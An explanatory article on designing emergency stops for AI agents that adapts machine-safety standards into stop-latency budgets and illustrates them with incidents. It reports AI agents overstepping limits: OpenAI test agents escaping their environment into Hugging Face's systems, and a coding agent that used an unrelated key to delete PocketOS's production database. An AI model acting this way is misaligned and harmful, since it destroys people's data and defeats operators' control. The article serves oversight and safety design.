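# Emergency stop controls for AI agents and how to guarantee their visibility, scope and speed

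## What an emergency stop for an AI agent is

An emergency stop for an AI agent is a control that immediately ends the agent's effects on the world, whatever the agent is doing, and keeps them ended until someone deliberately restarts it. An AI agent is an AI model together with a program that lets it act over many steps, such as running commands, editing files, writing to databases and sending email, often with nobody watching. Emergency stops come from factories, where anyone near a machine can press a red button that cuts power to its motor. An agent has no single part that can be shut off to end all its effects, because they pass through several programs, often on different computers, and some of those programs keep working after the agent itself has halted.

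### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only writes text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program called a harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, sends back the results, and repeats this until the work is done. Joshi built one such harness and tested ten others by hand.

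The model's part is to make a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a command, write to a database, send a message or the like. As Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a model told to send an e-mail produces only a request. The message goes out only if the program that holds the mail account sends it.

A step is one request to the model plus the tool calls that follow from it. An agent can take a long run of steps, called a burst, without waiting for a person. Many harnesses also let an agent start sub-agents, which work on parts of the task and make their own tool calls, so that several actions run at the same time.

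Some tool calls only read data, while others have a side effect, which is a change outside the agent, such as a sent e-mail or a deleted record. A stop can prevent a side effect only before the commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer take the effect back by itself. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the examples of a mail system accepting an e-mail for delivery and a request capturing a payment. After the commit point, people can only repair the effect with a refund, a correction or a backup.

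A stop can act at several places along this path. Someone can tell the model to halt, either in a conversation message or inside a tool's output, but this works only if the model complies in its next output. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) compares these two channels. The harness can refuse to start another tool call or send the model another request, which prevents new actions but doesn't end running commands unless the harness also kills them. An operator can also remove the agent's access to the systems it changes by revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection. Perez stresses that the program around the model is conventional software, so such measures stop it whatever the model produces. Each sub-agent may have its own running commands and its own access, so a stop that reaches only the first agent leaves the others running.

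### A worked example

An imaginary company uses an agent to correct its customer records. The agent has four workers, sub-agents that go through the database in parallel and together correct 2 records a second. The agent sometimes issues a bulk change, a single tool call that alters up to 2,000 records in 40 seconds, or 50 records a second. The other workers wait while it runs. Bulk changes take up 2% of the running time, so if each one lasts the full 40 seconds, a new one starts about every 33 minutes.

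Suppose the agent misreads an instruction and starts swapping the billing and delivery addresses in every record it updates. The owner of the records can tolerate at most 100 wrong ones, so somebody has to notice the mistake and stop the agent before it passes that limit. The agent normally updates 2 records a second, but during a bulk update it gets through 50 a second, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be doing when the mistake begins.

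### The emergency stop in machine safety

Machine builders take their definition of an emergency stop from the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850. The standard defines it as a function, triggered by a single human action, that is meant to avert or reduce hazards to people, the machine or work in progress.

Several of ISO's other requirements apply to agents almost word for word. The stop must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. For an agent, this means the stop must work during a burst, during a retry after a network failure, and while an approval request is open on the screen.

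The stop must also hold until a person resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. Software can easily violate these requirements because harnesses are good at resuming interrupted work. In one fault that Joshi lists, tagged as believed but not tested, a crash marker remains after a deliberate stop, and the harness resumes the stopped work at the next restart. A stop that a queued message or a scheduled job can undo does not meet ISO's definition.

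ISO also requires designers to build the stop so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing it. In the example, the designer has to work out beforehand what a half-finished bulk change will do to next week's invoices, so that an employee who sees addresses going wrong doesn't have to do so before pressing the button.

ISO calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure" and forbids builders to use it in place of other safeguards. This is because an emergency stop does nothing until someone recognises the danger and acts, whereas a fixed guard over a blade protects people even when nobody is paying attention. For an agent, the equivalents of a guard are narrow permissions, backups, and actions that need approval in advance. For example, a rule that the agent may write only to a copy of the customer database would protect the original records even when nobody is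 there to press the stop.

ISO also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Some agents nearly fit this exemption. If an agent's only dangerous action is a single large payment that commits instantly, no person can stop it in time, so the protection has to come before the payment.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop by what happens to the power. The machine examples in the table below come from *Standards and options for e-stops*, a collection of answers from manufacturers' engineers in the trade publication Control Design. The right-hand column applies the same distinction to the agent that corrects customer records.

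| Category | On a machine | On the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately. Someone pulls the plug and waits until the machine has run down. | An operator revokes the agent's database login and kills its processes. Writes break off wherever they happen to be. |
| 1 | The drive slows the motor along a set ramp, and the power goes off once the motor stands still. | The harness starts nothing new, completes or undoes the record in hand, and notes which records it has changed. Then the agent loses its login. |
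| 2 | A normal production stop: the machine halts and the power stays on. | The workers halt but keep their login and their place in the task. |

An emergency stop on a machine must be category 0 or 1, and a risk assessment determines which. Category 2 does not qualify because it leaves the power on, so the machine can start again without any further measure. An agent that keeps its login after a stop has the same problem, because a single message can make it write again.

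Cutting power immediately is not always the best way to stop a machine. Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023) gives two examples. A large drum or flywheel that loses power can keep turning, and remain dangerous, for a long time, while a drive that brakes it under power stops it sooner. An unstable load could fall over if the machine halted abruptly, so the machine needs to slow down more gradually.

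Stopping an AI agent abruptly can leave its work running or half finished. A job that the agent has already handed to a database server may keep running after the agent's processes are dead, and killing the harness may remove the only program that could have cancelled the job. An abrupt stop can also leave a transfer that has debited one account but not yet credited the other. In such cases category 1 is the better choice, because it gives the agent's software a moment to reach a safe state, in which people can leave the agent and the systems it touched as they are without further harm. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act uses similar wording where it requires a stop for high-risk systems.

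The comparison is limited because a motor slows down throughout its ramp, while an agent that gets time to wind down can go on doing harm at full speed until the time is up. A category 1 stop for an agent therefore needs a short, fixed time limit, followed by an immediate cut-off. It also needs a narrow definition of the work the agent may finish. If the harness in the example lets the agent "finish what it is doing" and this means the bulk change, the agent may alter another 2,000 records before it stops.

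### Controls that resemble an emergency stop

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a range of ways to interrupt an agent, from throttling or pausing it, to isolating it, to terminating it. An emergency stop is at the severe end of this range, but products and manuals use similar words for milder or different controls.

A pause stops the agent so that it can resume later. Much like a category 2 stop, it keeps the agent's access and its place in the task. It is suitable when something looks odd but nobody has found any damage yet.

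An approval gate is a point at which the harness holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. The harness's rules determine when this happens, whereas a person chooses when to trigger an emergency stop, usually after the harm has begun. A rejection also applies to only one action, so if somebody refuses a bulk change, the four workers can continue their ordinary corrections.

A timeout ends a wait after a set time, without any human judgment. It does not depend on whether the agent is causing harm, so an agent can ruin thousands of records well within its time limit. A "timed out" message may mean only that the harness has stopped waiting, and the command may still be running. In one mode of Joshi's own harness, a command with a 3-second timeout was shown as timed out but kept running and completed its side effect, and the harness did not return control for 45 seconds.

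Cancelling a task ends one piece of work but leaves the rest of the agent free to act. In the example, cancelling one worker leaves three others running, and the agent can start the same task again. Most people would at least expect the cancelled task to be over, which Khan defines as the run having no further effects once the caller has observed the cancellation. Khan found that on several widely used frameworks for building agents, a tool running in a separate thread could still take effect after that point.

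Withdrawing a model from service affects every agent built on it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts, and it finished restoring them on July 1. A withdrawal like this prevents agents from getting further replies from the model, but it does not stop commands that thousands of harnesses have already started. It may not even stop the agents, because some of the harnesses Joshi describes switch to a backup model when the usual one is unavailable.

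### What a useful stop promises

An emergency stop for an AI agent is worth having if people notice when they need it and can reach it, if it stops everything the agent has started, and if it takes effect within a stated time. It fails if it misses any one of these conditions, even if it meets the other two.

An emergency stop that halts a whole machine immediately is still useless until someone thinks to use it. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. None pressed the marked stop button, although, as Perez observes, pressing it takes no expertise or permission. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21,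 and the man died ten days later. People who watch over an AI agent have a harder task than those riders, because wrong addresses in a database look much like right ones.

Khan's experiments show that a pause can cover too little even when the person does everything right. The agent requests approval for one action and its run shows as paused, but a second action from the same step still goes ahead. By the time the person clicks "reject", the second action has already sent an e-mail or made a payment. Khan reproduced this fault on all five of the tested frameworks that ask before an action runs. How often it happens in practice is less clear. Live models driving unmodified frameworks produced it in 215 of 1,200 runs, but in more natural customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. It occurs when actions run in parallel, as they do with the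 four workers in the example.

Delay alone can also defeat a stop. In Joshi's harness, a person pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for interrupting a program, during a 30-second command. The model immediately received the result "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect, and the program exited only after about 30 seconds. This happened in all three attempts. These runs come from one mode of one harness, so they do not show how common the fault is, but they illustrate why the useful measure is stop latency, the time from the stop command to the last side effect, rather than the time until a message appears. If the agent in the example continued a bulk change for 30 seconds after the stop command, it would alter another 1,500 records, fifteen times as many as the owner can tolerate.

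## Working out how fast the stop must be

How fast an emergency stop must be depends on how much damage people can tolerate and how quickly the agent causes it. Dividing the tolerable damage by the rate gives the longest time that can pass between the agent's first wrong action and its last side effect. In the customer-records example, the owner can tolerate 100 wrong records and the agent normally changes 2 a second, so the last wrong change must happen within 50 seconds of the first.

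A time limit chosen because it is a round number can be too loose or stricter than necessary. A limit of one minute would let this agent spoil 120 records. For an agent that files one report an hour, the same limit would require someone to watch a screen all day for almost no benefit.

The figure for tolerable damage should come from someone who knows what a repair involves. For customer records, it might be the number of addresses that staff can check by hand before the next invoices go out. The owner should settle the figure before the agent starts work, because nobody has time to work it out during an incident.

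### The parts of the stopping time

The stopping time runs from the agent's first wrong action, which nobody recognizes as wrong at the time, until the last side effect occurs. Five things have to happen in between.

| Part | In the customer-records example |
|---|---|
| Noticing | An employee sees an address that doesn't look right. |
| Deciding | The employee concludes that the agent is swapping addresses and that this justifies a stop. |
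| Reaching the control | The employee opens the agent's page and presses the stop button. |
| Delivering the command | The command travels to the harness and to all four workers. |
| Ending what is under way | The workers start nothing new, and the database completes or undoes the records in hand. |

A person has to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and reach the button. The software then halts the agent, and the time this takes is the stop latency. A supplier who promises that an agent halts "within a second" may be describing only the stop latency, and most of the damage may already have happened by the time anyone presses the button.

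The time it takes to notice a problem is the hardest part to estimate. Perez reports that in realistic tests agents tend to drift, taking steps that each look sensible until they cross a line, so there may be no single action that looks alarming. The people responsible for an agent may also be looking in the wrong place. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and by Perez's account OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

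### The separation distance in machine safety

Machine builders solve a similar problem by placing safeguards far enough from the danger. A light curtain, for example, is a row of light beams in front of a machine that triggers a stop when a hand breaks one of them. If the curtain is too close to the blade, the hand reaches the blade before it has stopped. Industrial Technology's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the principle that any dangerous movement must stop before any part of the body can reach the danger point.

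The standard that turns this principle into a calculation is ISO 13855. ISO (2024) published its third and current edition in November 2024, replacing the edition of 2010. The safety-equipment maker Pilz gives the current formula in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- S is the distance between the safeguard and the danger point, in millimetres. It may not be less than 100.
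- K is the speed at which the person approaches. It is 2,000 millimetres a second for hands and arms, while guidance from the German accident insurers' association DGUV uses the standard's walking speed of 1,600.
- T is the total stopping time, from the moment the safeguard detects the person until the dangerous movement has ended.
- DDS allows for how far someone can reach through, over or under the safeguard before it responds.
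- Z covers supplements that depend on how the device measures and where the builder uses it.

Older guides often print the 2010 version, S = (K × T) + C, which has a single term for the additions. Both versions are based on speed multiplied by time.

Suppose a press takes 0.2 seconds to stop after a hand breaks the beam. The hand can travel 400 millimetres in that time, so the light curtain must be at least that far away, plus the additions. If the brake wears and the press now takes 0.25 seconds, the hand can travel 500 millimetres. The curtain is then 100 millimetres too close, even though it still detects hands just as well. An agent's stop can become too slow in the same way, with no visible change to the button, when somebody adds a slower tool or a longer queue behind it.

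### The same calculation for an agent

For an agent, the damage budget takes the place of the distance, and the rate of side effects takes the place of the approach speed:

effects landed = (rate × total time) + effects already past recall

The last term covers effects that have passed their commit point but have not yet landed. Suppose the database in the example accepted corrections in batches that could not be withdrawn, and applied each batch all at once. If 20 wrong corrections were waiting in a batch, they would still land, leaving only 80 of the tolerable 100. At 2 a second, the limit would fall from 50 seconds to 40. The example has no such batches, so the whole 100 is available.

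The total time, T, also covers more for an agent than for a press. A press's light curtain detects the hand automatically, so T includes only the equipment's response time. A person has to trigger an agent's emergency stop, so T must include the time that person takes to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and reach the control.

### Slow and fast phases

The 50-second limit applies only while the agent makes ordinary corrections. During a bulk change, the agent alters 50 records a second, so the limit drops to 2 seconds (100 ÷ 50).

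Averaging the two rates gives a time limit that is wrong for both phases. Bulk changes take up 2% of the running time, so the average is 0.98 × 2 plus 0.02 × 50, or 2.96 records a second. Dividing 100 by 2.96 gives a limit of about 34 seconds. That is stricter than necessary for ordinary work, since the agent would spoil only 68 records in that time. During a bulk change it would spoil about 1,700, seventeen times as many as the owner can tolerate.

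| Phase | Records a second | Time until 100 are wrong | Wrong after 34 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corrections | 2 | 50 seconds | 68 |
| Bulk change | 50 | 2 seconds | about 1,700 |

A mistake happens at a particular moment, so the designer has to calculate the stop's time limit for each phase rather than from an average over hours of running. The stop must meet the shortest limit, or the designer must keep the agent out of that phase.

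Although bulk changes are rare, the 50-second limit will sometimes let an agent spoil too many records. A bulk change lasts 40 seconds, and a new one begins about every 2,000 seconds. A 50-second mistake overlaps a bulk change if it begins during the change or in the 50 seconds before it, which together make up 90 seconds in every 2,000. If mistakes begin at random moments, about 4.5% of them, or one in 22, will exceed the limit on spoiled records even though everyone reacts on time. In the worst case, the whole bulk change falls within the 50 seconds and the agent spoils 2,020 records.

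### Sharing out the 50 seconds

For ordinary corrections, the company can divide the 50 seconds between the person and the software. If it gives the person 45 seconds and the software 5, the agent spoils up to 90 records before anyone presses the button and up to 10 afterwards.

Giving the person most of the time makes sense because people are slower and less predictable than software. Whether 45 seconds is enough depends on how quickly people notice a problem and react to it, which depends on what the screen shows them. The software's 5 seconds are a hard requirement for whoever builds the stop, because there is no spare time elsewhere. If the software takes 15 seconds, the person has only 35.

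No division of the time between the employee and the software works for a bulk change. The software would let through 250 records in its 5 seconds, exceeding the owner's limit even if the employee pressed the button the instant the mistake began. Speeding up the software to 1 second would leave the employee 1 second to notice the mistake, decide and reach the control.

If the time needed to stop an agent can't be shortened, the agent has to act more slowly. Perez makes this point about railways, where the physics of braking fixes the time a train needs to stop, so regulators limit the speed and spacing of trains. The company in the example could do the same by capping bulk changes at 2 records a second. A change to 2,000 records would then take almost 17 minutes instead of 40 seconds, which may be acceptable for work that isn't urgent. The company could also require approval before bulk changes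 or confine them to a copy of the database. If it needs to change live records at full speed, it needs a stop that works without a person.

### Where the comparison with machines fails

A standard can give one number for the top speed of the human arm because that speed is fairly stable. But an agent's rate can jump 25-fold from one tool call to the next, as in the example, and a new tool can raise it further. A measured rate is therefore a safe basis for a limit only if the harness or the database prevents the agent from exceeding it.

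Agents with access to a file system can be much faster than the one in the example. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's claim that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in that time. The developer has since removed the Reddit post that made the claim, and nobody appears to have confirmed it. If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second and would have exceeded a tolerance of 100 files in about a fifth of a second.

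Effects also differ in severity, so counting them all equally would make the calculation meaningless. A hundred swapped addresses may take a day's work to correct, while one deleted customer history may be worse than all of them. The designer can instead set a separate tolerance for each kind of effect and use the shortest resulting time limit. For some kinds, such as large payments, the tolerance and therefore the time limit will be zero.

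It is hard to know how often agents do something irreversible. The best available estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, judge each call from its context, and Claude could not always tell real actions from tests. At that rate, an agent making two tool calls a second would do something irreversible about once a minute.

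Finally, the damage may keep growing after the agent has stopped. ISO 13855 excludes hazards such as flying fragments, fumes and radiation, which can reach a person away from the danger point. Much of what agents do can also cause harm away from where it happened. A wrong address in a database does little harm until an invoice run uses it, and then each wrong record sends a letter to the wrong house. If the invoices go out at six o'clock, the company has a second deadline, regardless of how many records the agent changes per second.

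### How long agents act without a person

The time limit matters most when nobody is watching the agent, so it helps to know how long agents run without hearing from a person. The same February 2026 study by Anthropic measured this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled and people came back from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

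These agents are used so much that even a one-in-a-thousand turn comes up regularly. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. Somebody who starts 50 typical turns a day would see one of the very long ones about once every 20 working days.

The records agent shows what the two lengths mean. If it made its mistake at the start of a 45-second turn of ordinary corrections, and the employee looked only when the turn was over, it would have spoiled 90 records, just within the limit. In a 45-minute turn it would spoil 5,400 by ordinary corrections alone. With the usual share of bulk changes the total would be about 8,000. (The average rate is the right one here, because the question is how much damage builds up over a long stretch.)

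Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Use of full automatic approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

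This is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about emergencies. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, hanging or excessive. The study does not measure how long a harmful action went on before someone interrupted it, which a designer would need to know. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it. Someone watching customer addresses change can't check the changes that way.

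Turn length is also an imperfect guide to how much an agent can do unattended. Sub-agents allow more work in the same time, and a faster model can finish the same work in a shorter turn. A company should therefore count the side effects of each turn as well as measure its length.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because a program kept sending unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The program was conventional trading software, not AI, but the case shows in unusual detail how the time before a stop gets used up. The facts come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

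Knight had been installing new code on its order router, the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function, which should have stopped sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been filled, and never retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server sent orders continuously. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

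Knight had its first chance to notice the problem well before any damage occurred. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

At the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. They could not easily tell what it was, because the account held positions from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, so viewers had to remember it. The screen also raised no alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, making its figures inaccurate.

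Knight seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. This matters when calculating a time limit because the rate of damage may rise during an incident, and attempts to fix the problem may be what raises it.

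Knight had put a figure on tolerable damage, a $2 million limit on the account, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Apparently, nobody had worked out how quickly the account could reach it either. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. If these built up evenly over 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the account passed its limit in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce it.

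A person could still have prevented most of the loss. Assuming the same even rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have left Knight with about a ninth of the positions. The staff could have done this without knowing what was wrong, but they needed a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

### The PocketOS database, 2026

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent destroyed the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

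The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a digital key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. With one request, the agent deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume. Crane says this took 9 seconds.

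Within 10 minutes, Crane had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive. But stopping the agent, even within one second of his noticing, would not have helped, because a single request had already caused all the damage. The company restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Railway later restored the database, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. PocketOS could not have counted on this, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

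Railway's remedy delays the deletion and leaves the speed of the agent and the people around it unchanged. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company already waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the person could undo the deletion during that time. Requests from programs, including the agent's, took effect immediately. Railway now applies the same 48-hour delay to those requests, which moves the commit point from the moment of the request to two days later. Crane's ten minutes were far too long when the deletion took 9 seconds, but they would be ample under the new rule.

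A delay like this protects the data only if the agent can't shorten it and someone checks the list of pending deletions before the two days are up. It also doesn't prevent an outage, because the service that depends on the database stops working as soon as the volume goes offline. PocketOS may have been able to tolerate only an hour or less without its database on a busy Saturday, so someone would still have had to notice the deletion and undo it long before the data was at risk.

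## Making the stop easy to see, reach and use

To stop an agent in time, a person has to notice that something is wrong and know that a stop exists. After using it, they also have to be able to tell whether it worked. A screen with a large red button above an unreadable log can make the stop easy to find but leave the problem hard to notice. In the customer-records example, the employee presses the button 45 seconds after the first swapped address.

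### Noticing that something is wrong

People can miss an agent's mistake even when checking its work is their only task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's program was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the check. The instructions told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

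Participants corrected the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). They easily recognised the faults that made the check fail. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed the silent defect, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did at least one check beyond the automatic one, but many of these checks could not have found the fault. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily show this, whereas a test with a charge and an equal refund did. In 35 attempts, participants produced a result that exposed the fault, but in five of those they looked at the result and did not understand what it meant. Similarly, an employee who opens a few customer records could look at a swapped address and not notice the error.

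Dissanayake and colleagues also used smart glasses to record where participants looked and a watch to measure their heart activity and breathing. Neither reliably distinguished the people who found a defect from those who missed it, so a company can't yet use such sensors to check whether a supervisor is paying attention. Time was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which participants corrected a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. These times include instructing the agent and repairing the program, so they are not reaction times, but they suggest that 45 seconds is short for anyone who has to find a mistake by inspection.

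The rate of noticing ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, so the overall figure of 39% is not a general rate. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result needs repeating with more participants.

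In ordinary use, people often aren't looking at the agent. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company about the waits, from 15 seconds to several minutes, while their agents worked. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But eleven also reported switching to other work, and seven to their phones or social media. Watching didn't always help. One participant reported missing the end of a run "all the time" despite looking out for it, and another, who could not judge the agent's steps, said, "I basically trust it."

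Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made without asking. In a test with 16 people, participants switched away less often and found gaps in their instructions, but reported a higher mental workload. Sidecar was meant to keep people involved in their work, and the test did not measure how quickly anyone stopped a harmful action.

People who supervise an agent closely can also focus too narrowly. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on websites with 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. It compared people working alone, an agent working alone, and an agent with a person who could watch, override and resume it. The supervised agents avoided more of the tricks than the unsupervised ones,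 but some still worked. Supervision also increased people's mental load and led to "attentional tunnelling", in which a person concentrates on one part of the screen and overlooks the rest. The agents in the study are now old, but the finding about people is more likely to still hold. Someone who is carefully following the agent's mouse pointer may therefore miss a warning in a corner of the screen.

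A simple status light can help people who are busy with something else. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small window that stays on top of other programs and shows a one-sentence summary, a picture of the agent's screen and a status colour. After each action, a second AI model compares the screen before and after to check whether the action had its intended result. The window turns yellow after more than three failures in a row and orange after more than six. After more than eight, it turns red and the agent is paused.

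Thirty participants answered arithmetic questions while an agent filled in a spreadsheet for them. They did better overall with Sidekick than when they worked alone or received text updates from the agent. The gain came from the spreadsheet task, where they stepped in earlier when the agent went wrong. Sidekick did not disrupt their arithmetic.

This kind of light is better at revealing that an agent is stuck than that it is efficiently doing the wrong thing. Sidekick checks each result against the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. If the agent has misread its instructions and made swapping addresses its subgoal, Sidekick may count every swap as a success and keep the window green.

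The employee in the example therefore needs to see the records as well as the agent's status. The agent's page could show a few recent changes with the old and new addresses side by side, so a swap appears as the same two addresses switching places. It could also show how many records the agent has changed in the past minute and whether a bulk change is running. A counter of completed corrections alone would look the same whether the corrections were right or wrong. To find out whether people spot a swap within 45 seconds, the company has to test the page on staff who aren't expecting a swap.

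### The escalator at Davis station

People may not use a stop button even when they can see the danger and a marked button is nearby. In the February 2026 accident at Davis station, no rider stopped the escalator that had trapped a man. About 12 people walked past, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. The first emergency call came after roughly 18 minutes, and staff reached the man more than 22 minutes after his fall.

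The button had most of the properties a designer would want. According to a statement by the MBTA, Boston's transit authority, in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, each escalator has a red button marked "STOP" at the top and another at the bottom, and anyone may press them in an emergency. The riders could see a person on the ground. Those who tried to help did so as they would for anyone who had fallen, and apparently did not think of the escalator as a machine they could switch off.

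Bystanders often do act. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. There were also few riders at Davis at that early hour, and they were passing on a parallel staircase.

The same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, when the rider fell backward and clothing caught at the bottom. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead pressed the emergency stop and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Perez says the escalator was stopped after about two minutes and notes that the MBTA had already run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. The campaign and the news coverage of the earlier death may each have helped. But this time the person who pressed the button was on the escalator just ahead of the rider who fell, so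 the two accidents do not show how much the reminders achieved.

Training and a clear duty do not guarantee that people will use a stop control either. Pilots are required to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report that they do so in only about 3% of such cases. They know how to do it and that they should, but they have to decide to give up a landing that may still turn out well. Aviation has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

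Someone supervising an agent can make the same kinds of mistake. An employee who sees a wrong address may correct it by hand, ask a colleague, or type a question to the agent, all of which leave the agent running. At Knight Capital, staff looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. The company in the example can make employees more likely to press stop by giving them one short rule, such as "if two addresses look wrong, press stop, then tell someone", and by letting them press the button on an ordinary day to see what happens. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) similarly advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach the escalator.

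### Where the control sits

ISO 13850, as quoted by the switch maker IDEC, requires machines to have an emergency stop at each operator control station, unless the risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary, and at other places the assessment identifies, such as entrances, exits and loading zones. People must be able to reach the device directly and operate it without danger, and a hand-operated one should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor.

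The height has no equivalent on a screen, but the principle that nobody should have to search or climb for the control still applies. For software, the measure is how long a person takes to get from whatever is on the screen to the button. If the employee in the example needs 15 seconds to find a browser tab, log in and open a menu, the agent spoils 30 records in that time.

An agent's control stations are all the pages from which somebody can start it, instruct it or approve its actions. Many programs show approval requests in a box that blocks the page behind it, including any stop button there, until the person answers. The box therefore needs its own stop button. A stop button should also stay in place as new text arrives. If it is attached to the latest message in a conversation that scrolls by itself, it moves while someone is trying to click it.

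The first person to see the damage may never use the agent's page. In the example, a customer service employee might open a record during a phone call and find the invoice going to the wrong house. A stop button in the customer database would let that employee stop the agent without first finding out which agent made the change and who is in charge of it.

### How it looks

Under both US rules and international standards, an emergency stop on a machine is red on a yellow background. *In Compliance Magazine* lists size, location and colour as the three things that make it easy to identify. The appearance of the other buttons is just as important. Pilz's *What colour must an area stop pushbutton be?* explains that an ordinary stop button should preferably be black, grey or white and must never be the same colour as an emergency stop.

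Red by itself means much less on a screen, where programs also use it for error messages, unread mail and buttons that delete things. A red emergency stop beside a red "Delete" button is no easier to find than a grey one, and a hurried person may press the wrong button. The design team can still follow part of the machine rule by choosing a colour and shape for the emergency stop and using them nowhere else in the program. Since some people can't distinguish red from green, the button also needs a word on it.

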